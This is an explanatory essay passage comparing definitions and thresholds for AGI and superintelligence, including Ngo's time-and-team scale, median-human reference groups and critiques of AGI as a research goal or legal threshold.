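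This AGI would already meet, or very nearly meet, Morris and colleagues' definition of ASI. Aguirre reserves "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses human abilities in all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise", whether through generality, quality, speed or something else. He suggests imagining, as a bare minimum, many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, coordinate extremely well and operate at 100 times human speed. Dealing with them would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

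That minimum is quite similar to Amodei's country, so the two writers may be describing nearly the same AI under different names. But "collective human expertise" could mean either everything the world's experts know or everything they could achieve by working together. A system with perfect recall of every textbook and journal might meet the first definition but be unable to run a research project.

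### Ngo's scale of time and team size

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a scale on which many of these bars fit. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The tasks get harder as t increases:

- 1 second: recognise an object in a picture, or say what happens if someone pushes a string
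- 1 minute: answer questions about a short passage, or look up a fact
- 1 hour: take an exam, or give a legal opinion
- 1 day: negotiate a business deal, or review a scientific paper
- 1 month: found a startup, or write an operating system
- 1 year: almost everything

Ngo stops at a year because people can almost always break a longer project, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into smaller parts. He chose time as the scale because he thought staying coherent over long periods was difficult for people and especially for language models. Longer tasks take a model further from the situations in its training, and they are slower and more expensive to train on. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs.

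One commenter objected that learning to be a surgeon takes longer than a year, and that people would still matter to the economy if AI could do every existing profession but couldn't learn new ones. Another argued that tasks of the same length can differ greatly. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, might each take a person a month, but the book can be summarised in pieces, while designing the lidar requires developing new concepts. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, though he expected it to master them closer together in time than people might think.

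The lidar objection matters even more when the scale includes groups, because a task that splits easily into shorter pieces is usually easy to share among several people. Ngo adds a second number to describe superhuman AI, so that a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working on a task for a year.

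Ngo also expects the first system that can handle tasks of a given length to be far better than any person at tasks a hundredth as long. For example, an AI that could match experts on 100-hour projects would far outperform everyone on a one-hour exam. If he is right, AI will beat the best individuals at short tasks well before it can replace them on long ones, so the bar for superintelligence needs to be higher than beating the best person at one-hour tasks.

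Multiplying t by n gives the number of person-years on the human side:

| Comparison | People (n) | Time (t) | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual, as in Bostrom's definition | 1 | Not specified, but at most a 40-year career | Up to 40 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 10,000 or more | 10 years | 100,000 or more |
| OpenAI's corporation, if it has 2 million employees | 2 million | 1 year (assumed) | 2 million |
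| Amodei's country, at ten times human speed | 50 million | 1 year (assumed) | 500 million |
| Ngo's superintelligence | 8 billion | 1 year | 8 billion |

Ngo's bar involves up to 80,000 times as many person-years as the one in the Google DeepMind report, but AI may close that gap quickly if running more copies can make up the difference. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would increase 80,000-fold in just under five years. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the growth continues, that all of it goes into running more copies and that every task divides perfectly among them.

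### What person-years leave out

A bar that allows more person-years isn't always harder to beat. Suppose the task is to find out whether a drug still works after five years. Ten thousand experts with ten years could run the trial, but eight billion people with only one year couldn't finish it. A system could therefore beat humanity's one-year effort at this task and still do worse than the much smaller organisation. Ngo's assumption that long projects split into shorter ones fails here, because the trial has to follow patients for five years however many people work on it.

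The corporation in the table, a large retailer, has 2 million person-years, 20 times the minimum for the organisation of experts. But most of a large retailer's employees stock shelves, drive lorries or serve customers, each working on a separate small task, while the experts all work on one problem. Matching the retailer's output might need many copies of a fairly ordinary system, plus robots, but beating the experts could need ideas that no ordinary system would have.

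The need for expertise also makes the last row less impressive than it looks. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and most adults know nothing about any particular research problem. Humanity is probably no better at answering a question in advanced physics than its physicists and the people who can support them, and a year is too short to train many more physicists. Having 8 billion people helps far more with a task such as photographing every street in the world.

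The Google DeepMind definition also assumes that its experts are well coordinated, while Ngo specifies only that the people work together. If these people have to organise themselves, they might spend much of the year deciding who does what, in thousands of languages. If a perfect manager instead assigns everyone the ideal task at the start, humanity becomes a much stronger opponent than it has ever been. These two versions of the same (t, n) could differ more than some rows in the table do.

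The comparison also depends on what tools the people have, and Ngo doesn't say whether his 8 billion may use AI. The 2010 condition closes this loophole for the organisation of experts.

Ngo suggests measuring the AI's computing power as a fraction of the world's total, but sets the question aside because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible fraction. His comparison limits the people's time but not the AI's, as he confirmed in a discussion under the post. An AI that took a century to beat a one-year human project would therefore pass, which seems wrong for a definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by adding that an ASI would work faster than its human opponents, perhaps ten or more times faster, so it would finish the experts' ten-year project within a year. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous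 AI* gives both sides the same infrastructure and the same limit on costs.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and they don't all pass the same bars.

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. At 1,000 times human speed, it would complete 40 years of work in about two weeks. The outside world would seem extremely slow to it, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, suggests it might cope partly by living in a virtual world. In ten years, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person could put 100,000 years of thought into one problem, as much as the smallest version of the expert organisation, without having to coordinate with anyone. But extra time only helps with problems that the mind could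 eventually solve. A median chess player with a year to think about each move would probably still lose to the world champion.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. It is especially good at tasks that split into parts, and its owner can improve it by adding more minds or organising them better. It could match a corporation's output, and with enough copies it might pass even Ngo's bar on tasks such as checking every line of the world's software. It could still lose to one gifted person at chess or poetry. It would then fail the Google DeepMind bar as well, because the organisation it is compared with may choose its best individual for any task.

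According to the EA Forum's entry, which is based on Bostrom's book, a collective superintelligence must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. If a company or the scientific community counts as a cognitive system, the collective must beat the best human collectives by a wide margin, whereas Bostrom's general definition only requires beating the best individual. The higher standard makes sense, because otherwise any well-run research institute that outperforms its best scientist might count as superintelligent.

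The third form, quality superintelligence, is the most obviously superhuman. It is at least as fast as a typical human mind but much more intelligent, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, and it can do things that people can't do in practice. It would easily beat the best person. An organisation could be harder to beat, because some tasks require a lot of work. If 5,000 engineers need four years to design an aircraft, the design takes 20,000 years of work. A single mind that needed a tenth of the effort, but worked at human speed, would take 2,000 years.

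Real systems would probably combine the three forms. Amodei's geniuses, for example, are better than the best people, faster than them and extremely numerous. Requiring a combination would also stop a system from qualifying on speed alone, as a fast but mediocre chatbot otherwise could. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* suggests that even the second level of OpenAI's scale would arguably be a speed superintelligence, since the software solves problems much faster than a person with a doctorate.

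### A million copies of a human-level system

Bostrom counts a group of AI systems as one superintelligence, as do Genewein and colleagues. The main reason to do so is fairness, since the human side of the comparison is also a group. An organisation of 10,000 experts counts as one opponent even though no single member could do its work, so it would be odd to limit the AI to one copy.

Unlike employees, copies of a model need no schooling. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies can also share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that experience makes to their internal settings, whereas human experts have to explain their discoveries to each other in words.

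The strongest reason for caution is that identical copies may make identical mistakes. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of proving a theorem. With 500 copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. But if the proof needs an idea the model cannot produce, the chance is zero however many copies there are. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but much harder for a business strategy or a novel.

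Counting copies also makes the label depend on hardware. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, a developer could run more copies than there are people alive for every copy that runs today. The same software could therefore be an AGI in one year and part of an ASI several years later. It makes more sense to apply "ASI" to the whole working system, including its computers, than to the software alone, just as the strength of a company depends on how many people it employs.

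Copies should count as one ASI when they work together on a task and produce a better result than the human group could. A million copies that each answer a different customer's questions are a very large workforce rather than one ASI, even if their total output exceeds a corporation's. OpenAI's phrase about productive activity doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the Google DeepMind standard does, because its experts all work on a single problem. Under this rule, a million copies of a median-human-level system wouldn't automatically be an ASI, since they might be no better at physics than a million randomly chosen adults. They would need to learn specialised skills first.

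A ban on superintelligence would face the same issue. If the legal limit applied only to what a single copy can do, a developer could stop training a model just before it matched the best humans and then legally run 50 million copies.

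## The case for dropping AGI and ASI as thresholds

Some researchers think a better definition of AGI won't help lawmakers with these problems, and would rather stop using AGI as a threshold.

### The fuzzy cloud

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than a single point. This vagueness did no harm in the early 2000s, because every existing system was so narrow that people could use "AGI" to point towards much more capable, general-purpose machines and be roughly understood. Similarly, a road sign that says only "London" is useful 300 miles away but not to a driver already there.

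Toner thinks the best AI systems are now inside the cloud of AGI definitions, meeting some and falling well short of others. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious commentators said that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. Toner imagines three people who could argue about when AGI will arrive without disagreeing about any fact, because each uses the word differently. One means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

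Toner argues that AGI is a poor threshold because AI progress is jagged, meaning that AI reaches human level in some abilities well before others. Suppose one definition of AGI requires human level in five of ten abilities, and another requires it in all ten. If AI reaches human level in all ten within a year, it meets both definitions at almost the same time. If it reaches human level in one ability every two years, starting in 2020, it meets the easier definition in 2028 and the harder one in 2038.

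In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

Toner would keep "superintelligence" because today's AI is still far enough outside that cloud for the word to indicate a direction. One reader replied that misleading definitions of ASI were already appearing too.

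### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

The US government's recent use of the word supports that reader. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", on their websites and in their letters, reports and policy documents. The order's reasoning, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), is that today's technology far exceeds what people imagined when the older term came into use.

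But the order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. A program that recommends films therefore counts as Super Intelligence in a federal report, although it falls far short of any researcher's definition of ASI.

The lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that organisations may have to manage two vocabularies, because statutes, state laws and contracts still use "AI". The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. That deadline fell on 28 November, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

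Other politicians have kept the older meanings. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, directed state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that have reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, and under the order's definition that ban would cover the film program.

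The industry also uses the terms inconsistently. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replaced "AI" with a "super" term on an earnings call, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. Giella quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, using "superintelligence" to mean something 1,000 times smarter than people in every field.

ASI can still be defined carefully, but a law against "superintelligence" would have to include its own definition, because readers can't rely on the ordinary meaning of the word.

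### Whether anything happens at the threshold

Toner's objection would be much weaker if everyone agreed on a definition. But in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nothing important would happen at the moment a system reached AGI, whichever definition people chose.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded once a bomb exploded, and the weapon changed world politics almost immediately. They expect AGI to have no obvious moment of arrival and no immediate effects.

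Economic effects would be slow because businesses have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive. Electricity and computers took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes about 2.7 times as large in 50 years, without any year that looks like a turning point.

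Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Knowledge about AI spreads quickly, and in 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive.

On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. An AI might be able to design an excellent drug trial, but it can't run one unless a hospital gives it patients. They therefore reject the idea that people will inevitably lose control once AI passes some level of capability. They expect companies to have good business reasons to supervise their systems, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons.

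The economic argument is strong, and METR's point about legal barriers to automation supports it. The argument about control is weaker, because it assumes people will keep withholding power from systems that would be more profitable if they had it.

AI research is also an exception to slow adoption. An AI that improves AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise, since its main user is the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect computing costs and the need for real-world data to slow this process, but they concede they could be wrong and recommend early warning systems for it. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate makes the exception look more important than it did in 2025. Still, a system could automate AI research without being AGI, or the reverse, so the exception is a better argument for monitoring AI research than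 for watching for AGI.

They also write that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical consequences. This was wrong about Microsoft at the time, because its contract with OpenAI still had the AGI clause, which OpenAI's board could trigger on its own, according to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*. The clause was gone by September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its Astra model, as Musser reports.

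### AGI as a goal for researchers

Some critics object mainly to AGI as something to aim for. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think the goal makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** researchers use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- **Bad science:** vague claims are hard to refute. For example, researchers described a model that linked objects to their visual context as having "imagination".
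- **Presumed neutrality:** deciding which abilities count as intelligence is partly an ethical and political choice, but it can look purely technical.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck determines the goal, as when researchers chase the top score on a popular test that has little to do with real use.
- **Generality debt:** developers promise a system that can do anything, and put off deciding what it is for.
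- **Exclusion:** users and experts in other fields have little say, partly because few people can afford the computers.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals instead, with more kinds of people choosing them. They would also share computing power more evenly among different approaches.

They consider the reply that a better definition would avoid the traps. They accept that the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues may help with some traps, and that future definitions might do better. But they think people like AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined it. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

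That goal is even vaguer than AGI, since almost any laboratory could claim to be pursuing it. Most of the paper's criticisms also don't apply to AGI as a marker. Safety inspectors may want to know when an AI can do most of what people can do, even if they don't want anyone to build it, just as a doctor may need to know when an infection has become an epidemic. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say that contested ideas such as privacy and fairness aren't inherently problematic.

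### Fast learning instead of generality

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, also calls for a new goal. It argues that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. People think of themselves as general because they seldom notice the tasks they can't do.

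They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead, an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, except that they refuse to call such a system general and don't want to measure progress against people.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to the claim that human intelligence is not general, arguing that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but it is a stronger objection to the name "AGI" than to the median-human yardstick, which only requires an AI to match people at tasks that people do.

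Their case for specialisation relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best on every possible problem. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, a program that always repeats the second digit is right for half of them (000, 011, 100 and 111). One that always guesses the opposite digit is right for the other half, and no other rule does better.

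The theorem implies much less about a world with patterns. If most real strings ended with a repeated digit, the first program would be better. Human tasks have much in common. For example, someone who learns to read can use that skill in both law and medicine.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that, because resources are limited, an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist. But they allow an exception for a system that sends each job to a specialised part of itself. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example of a general assistant that is poor at chess but can download a chess program and win. To its user, this is a single system that can play chess well alongside its other tasks, so specialisation may be a way to build AGI rather than an alternative to it.

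SAI also lacks a clear threshold, because Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify how fast a system has to learn or which tasks outside human ability are useful enough to count. They criticise the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter because checking whether a system meets it would take an ever-growing set of tests, but checking that an AI can learn "any task humans can do" would be at least as hard.

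### Why people still want a threshold

Forecasters need a stated event, or nobody can tell whether they were right. The parties to a contract can often use a date instead, as OpenAI and Microsoft eventually did. A treaty to prevent superintelligence couldn't use a date, because nobody knows when a dangerous system will exist. It would need a description that inspectors could check.

These are good reasons to have definitions, but the definitions don't need the word "AGI". The Forecasting Research Institute's question about 90th-percentile professionals would work equally well under any other name, and fewer people would confuse it with the Metaculus questions.

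A vague term can still rank some systems. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, and higher in most of them. GPT-5's overall score is therefore at least as high however the domains are weighted, so people who disagree about what AGI is can agree on which model was closer to it. A chess computer and a chatbot can't be ranked this way, because each is better than the other at something. A regulator also can't tell from a ranking alone when a rule should start to apply.

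Gradual change is a poor reason to reject a threshold. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", but many useful thresholds are arbitrary. In most of the United States, the legal limit for drivers is a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, although impairment doesn't jump at that level. The limit is useful because police can measure blood alcohol and because higher levels reliably make driving more dangerous. AGI is currently a worse threshold on both counts, because evaluators disagree about how to measure it and, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say, the link between capability and effects is loose.

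### What the substitutes lose

One alternative is to test for specific capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warns that AI's abilities are uneven, so it could already be dangerous in some ways while remaining weak in others. A regulator who waited for AGI might act too late. But capability tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to list, and a system with broad abilities is more likely to cause harm that nobody expected.

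Toner recommends choosing a milestone according to the change it might cause. For someone worried about an intelligence explosion, that milestone is fully automated AI research. It is probably the best substitute for AGI in claims about takeoff, because it describes the step that would speed up progress.

Partial automation is harder to interpret. Suppose a project needs 100 days of researchers' work followed by 100 days of experiments. If AI does 80% of the researchers' work almost instantly, the project takes 120 days instead of 200, making it about 1.7 times as fast. If AI does 95%, the project takes 105 days and is still only 1.9 times as fast. A company could report that AI does nearly all of its researchers' work when its progress has not yet doubled in speed. Outsiders would also depend on the company for both the share of work automated and the speedup, and neither number would show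 whether the AI was any good at medicine or law.

Toner's other suggestions have different weaknesses:

| Milestone | What it might warn of | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| AI as adaptable as people | Massive, permanent job losses | An easy test, since evaluators disagree about how to count earlier experience |
| AI that can supply its own energy and chips | AI that no longer needs people | Early warning of dangers that don't require factories or robots |
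| AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration | A need to treat AI differently | Any direct connection with ability, and there is no accepted test |
| Civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year | A radically transformed world | Time to prepare, because the transformation would already have begun |

The energy milestone follows advice from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people lose interest. Almost everyone would understand the milestone and could agree on whether it had happened. But an AI could outperform every human organisation for years before anyone built enough power stations to meet it.

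## Which people the median is taken over

A median-human threshold for AGI depends on which people the median is taken over. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at the median performance of "today's humans" and cite the "Competent AGI" level of Morris and colleagues as the same standard. But that level uses the median of skilled adults, which is much higher on any task that most people have never learned.

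### The levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues first published their levels in 2023. Each level has a narrow version and a general one.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
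| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this level is ASI) |

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. The chatbots of 2023, for example, were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks. Morris and colleagues hesitate to put a number on "most". They expect it to be a very high percentage but probably not 100%, since people count as generally intelligent even though their abilities also vary across tasks.

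The comparison group changes twice in the table, from an unskilled person to skilled adults and then to everyone. Morris and colleagues seem to lose track of this when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people draw badly, so beating them doesn't show that DALL-E 2 could match an artist at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, who would be a very good illustrator.

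Genewein and colleagues probably mean the median of everyone, despite the citation. They say that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall between their AGI and their ASI. A system at the median of skilled adults would already be as good as the median doctor, lawyer or physicist, which is hard to distinguish from expert level. An expert-level system can therefore only fall above their AGI if AGI is set at the lower bar, the median of everyone.

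### From one percentile to the other

Suppose 2% of adults can program and everyone else would score below them on a programming test. A group of 10,000 adults would then include 200 programmers. The median programmer would outscore about 100 of the other programmers and all 9,800 non-programmers. That is about 9,900 people, which puts the median programmer at the 99th percentile of all adults. The median adult can't program and would score close to zero.

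An AI that wrote one short working program would therefore beat the median adult. To be Competent in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, it would have to beat about 100 programmers. An AI exactly as good as the median programmer is Competent in their scheme, but it would be Exceptional if they applied the same percentiles to all adults.

The general rule is:

percentile among all adults = (1 − s) + s × q

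Here s is the share of adults who have the skill, and q is the percentile among those who do. With s = 0.02 and q = 0.5, this gives 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. The gap between the two medians shrinks as the skill becomes more common:

| Share of adults with the skill | Where the median skilled adult stands among all adults | Where the median adult stands among skilled adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99th percentile | Below all of them |
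| 20% | 90th percentile | Below all of them |
| 60% | 70th percentile | 17th percentile |
| 98% | 51st percentile | 49th percentile |

When fewer than half of adults have a skill, the median adult doesn't have it. Comparing an AI with the median adult then shows little more than whether the AI has any ability in that area.

The difference also disappears at the top of the scale. If q is 100%, the formula gives 100% for any s, because the best programmer among programmers is also the best programmer among all adults. The choice of group therefore matters a lot for AGI, but not for an ASI that has to beat everyone.

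*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* mentions a popular view that AI already counts as AGI if it writes, codes and analyses better than the average person. Coding adds very little to this claim, since the average person can't code. Writing is a more serious test, because most adults have practised it for years.

### Arguments over the right group

The best case for taking the median over everyone comes from a LessWrong post of July 2025, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*. It objects mainly to definitions in which AGI can do anything that any human can do on a computer. Some humans are geniuses, so a system needs the abilities of a genius to meet such a definition. People then call this "human-level" and conclude that AI is far from it, although almost every human falls far short of it too. The post argues for a definition that at least the average person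 would meet, and suggests "weak ASI" for a system as capable as the best humans.

One reply took the opposite view, that a definition of AGI shouldn't include most humans, because humanity's most interesting achievements depend on things most people can't do, and because readers who have spent years hearing that AGI could kill everyone will expect the word to refer to something that dangerous. These are good reasons to name the more powerful system, but they don't show that an AI must be able to do original physics before it is as capable as a person.

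In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo also prefers experts, because ordinary people have so little experience of most tasks. Ngo considers beating "most humans" at coding or chess neither well defined nor particularly relevant. The objection about relevance is stronger than the one about definition. An AI has clearly beaten most humans at chess if more than half of them would lose to it, but it's unclear how to test someone who doesn't know the rules. They might forfeit, move pieces at random or spend an hour with a rule book first, and the median would be different in each case.

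But a group of skilled adults can be too small. If one engineer has spent months designing a device, that engineer is the only adult skilled at answering questions about it, and so is the median. Ngo replied to a similar example that testing an AI on one expert's own project is a kind of overfitting, and that questions about the whole field would be fairer. If an evaluator who uses the skilled median divides work too finely, the bar rises from a typical practitioner towards the world's leading specialist.

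Another reply to the LessWrong post proposed using the median human after one month of training in the task. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, but after a month the median person could play a reasonable beginner's game. This sets the bar above zero without requiring professional skill, and it gives everyone in the sample the same preparation. Its weakness is that some tasks, such as surgery, take far longer than a month to learn.

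The original poster accepted the idea but changed "one month" to "appropriate training", which for surgery would take many years. Even with that training, the median adult would probably be worse at surgery than the median working surgeon, because medical schools select their students and some of those students later drop out.

For *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues chose adults with at least an upper secondary education. They wanted to cover the full range of human ability, but also to predict how an AI would do in real situations, which often need knowledge that people acquire at school and as adults. The sample suits their purpose because they test broad faculties, such as attention and reasoning, that everyone has to some degree, so the median isn't zero. The same sample would be little help with a programming test, since most people who finished school can't program.

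The education requirement can still change the result. Suppose 40% of all adults can solve a certain algebra problem, but 60% of those who finished upper secondary school can. The median adult in the sample would then succeed even though the median adult in the world would fail.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, prefer the world's population as the reference group. They object that many human baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, often graduate students, colleagues or online workers, and often from rich Western countries. Nobody can test a random sample of humanity on every question, so they use language models to estimate how such a sample would score. They give the model the question, the score of a group that answered it, and descriptions of that group and of the world's population.

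Romero and colleagues checked the method by having models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger people. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own score. On an international school test in mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated less well with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted scores did (about 0.83). The adjustment therefore seems to have made the estimates worse on the test that covered the most countries and was most like the whole world. They think better models and data could fix this, but the method is currently too unreliable for deciding whether an AI has passed the world's median.

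Romero and colleagues would also replace the median with a scale. In its original form, the lowest band contains tasks that at least 10% of the world's population can do, the next contains tasks that between 1% and 10% can do, and so on. Everything the median person can do is in the lowest band. Unlike a comparison with the median, such a scale could show how far an AI had progressed through the skills that most people lack.

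### Nobody is the median person

Even if the bar is the median of all adults, a typical adult wouldn't reach it on every task. If ten abilities were unrelated, an adult's chance of being at or above the median on all of them would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

The US Air Force found a similar problem with body measurements. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, measured 4,063 airmen and looked for men who were about average in ten dimensions that matter for clothing, such as height, sleeve length and waist. Daniels counted a man as about average in a dimension if he was within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that included about a quarter to a third of the men for most measurements. Daniels then went through the dimensions one at a time, removing everyone outside the range. The last column below shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated.

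| Measurements applied | Men remaining | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| 3 | 143 | 82 |
| 5 | 28 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

More men passed the early rounds than chance would predict, because body measurements are correlated. A man of average height is more likely than others to have arms of average length. Even so, no one passed every round. Daniels concluded that designers should work with the range of people who will use a product rather than the average man. The test was harsher than the one for AGI, since an airman could fail by being too large or too small, while an AI only has to be good enough.

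Correlation helps more when people only have to be at or above the median. Suppose a person's score on each ability is the sum of a general part, which is the same for all ten abilities, and a separate part for that ability alone. If all eleven parts are drawn independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero, any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5. Someone whose general part is −1 is above the median on an ability only if the separate part is more than 1. To be above the median on all ten, a person therefore needs every separate part to be higher than the general part with its sign reversed. Each of these eleven numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

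The same reasoning makes every count from 0 to 10 equally likely, which shows how much the word "most" softens the requirement:

| Abilities at or above the median | People who qualify, if abilities are unrelated | People who qualify, if correlations are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| At least 9 | 1% | 18% |
| At least 8 | 5% | 27% |
| At least 6 | 38% | 45% |

The share that counts as "most" matters more here than the correlation does. If it is six out of ten, nearly half of people qualify, and the yardstick roughly describes a typical adult. If it is nine out of ten, which is closer to the "very high percentage" that Morris and colleagues have in mind, more than four in five people fall short even with the correlation.

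Professional skills are different, because learning one takes time away from learning the others. A brilliant programmer might have made a good surgeon, but very few people become both.

### How reliable the human scores are

Even after choosing a group, evaluators have to measure how well its members do. With a random sample of 100 people, an AI at the true median could easily appear anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile. The error is larger for rare skills. If 2% of adults can program, a random sample of 1,000 adults would include only about 20 programmers, and an AI at the programmers' true median could appear anywhere from about the 28th to the 72nd percentile. Evaluators who want the median of skilled people therefore have to decide who counts as skilled and recruit those people specifically.

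Whether an AI outperforms the median human can depend on which people are counted. *ExAct* (2025) tests whether people and AI models can judge how well someone performs a physical activity on video. Coaches and other professionals with more than ten years of experience often scored above 80%, and about 95% for football and bouldering. People without that expertise scored between 60% and 70%. An AI that scored 75% would beat the non-experts but not the professionals.

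The conditions of a test can matter as much as the people who take it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a person or an AI answers questions about a picture. About half included no human score. Another 28% gave a human score without saying how many people took the test, and only one report mentioned a time limit.

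Kang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 153 people and 960 questions from ten of these tests. They showed some pictures for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as the participant wanted. Participants saw the question either before or after the picture. They answered 67% correctly when they saw the picture briefly and the question afterwards, and 81% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Thirteen of the 20 AI models in the study beat people under the first set of conditions, but only six did under the second.

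One of the tests asks about small details in large images, and its published human score was about 99%. In the experiment, people scored 61% on a sample of its questions under the easiest conditions. Kang and colleagues suggest that the details may have been too small to see on a screen of fixed size, and recommend letting people zoom in. If so, the 61% partly reflects the limits of the screen and is not a reliable measure of human ability.

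Effort also affects the median. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks evaluators to disclose at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. It warns that people who lack time, tools or good incentives may set an artificially low bar, which makes an AI look more dangerous than it is. In a median-human test of AGI, bored participants who click through the questions likewise lower the median, and a company that wanted to announce AGI early would have little reason to pay people to try harder.

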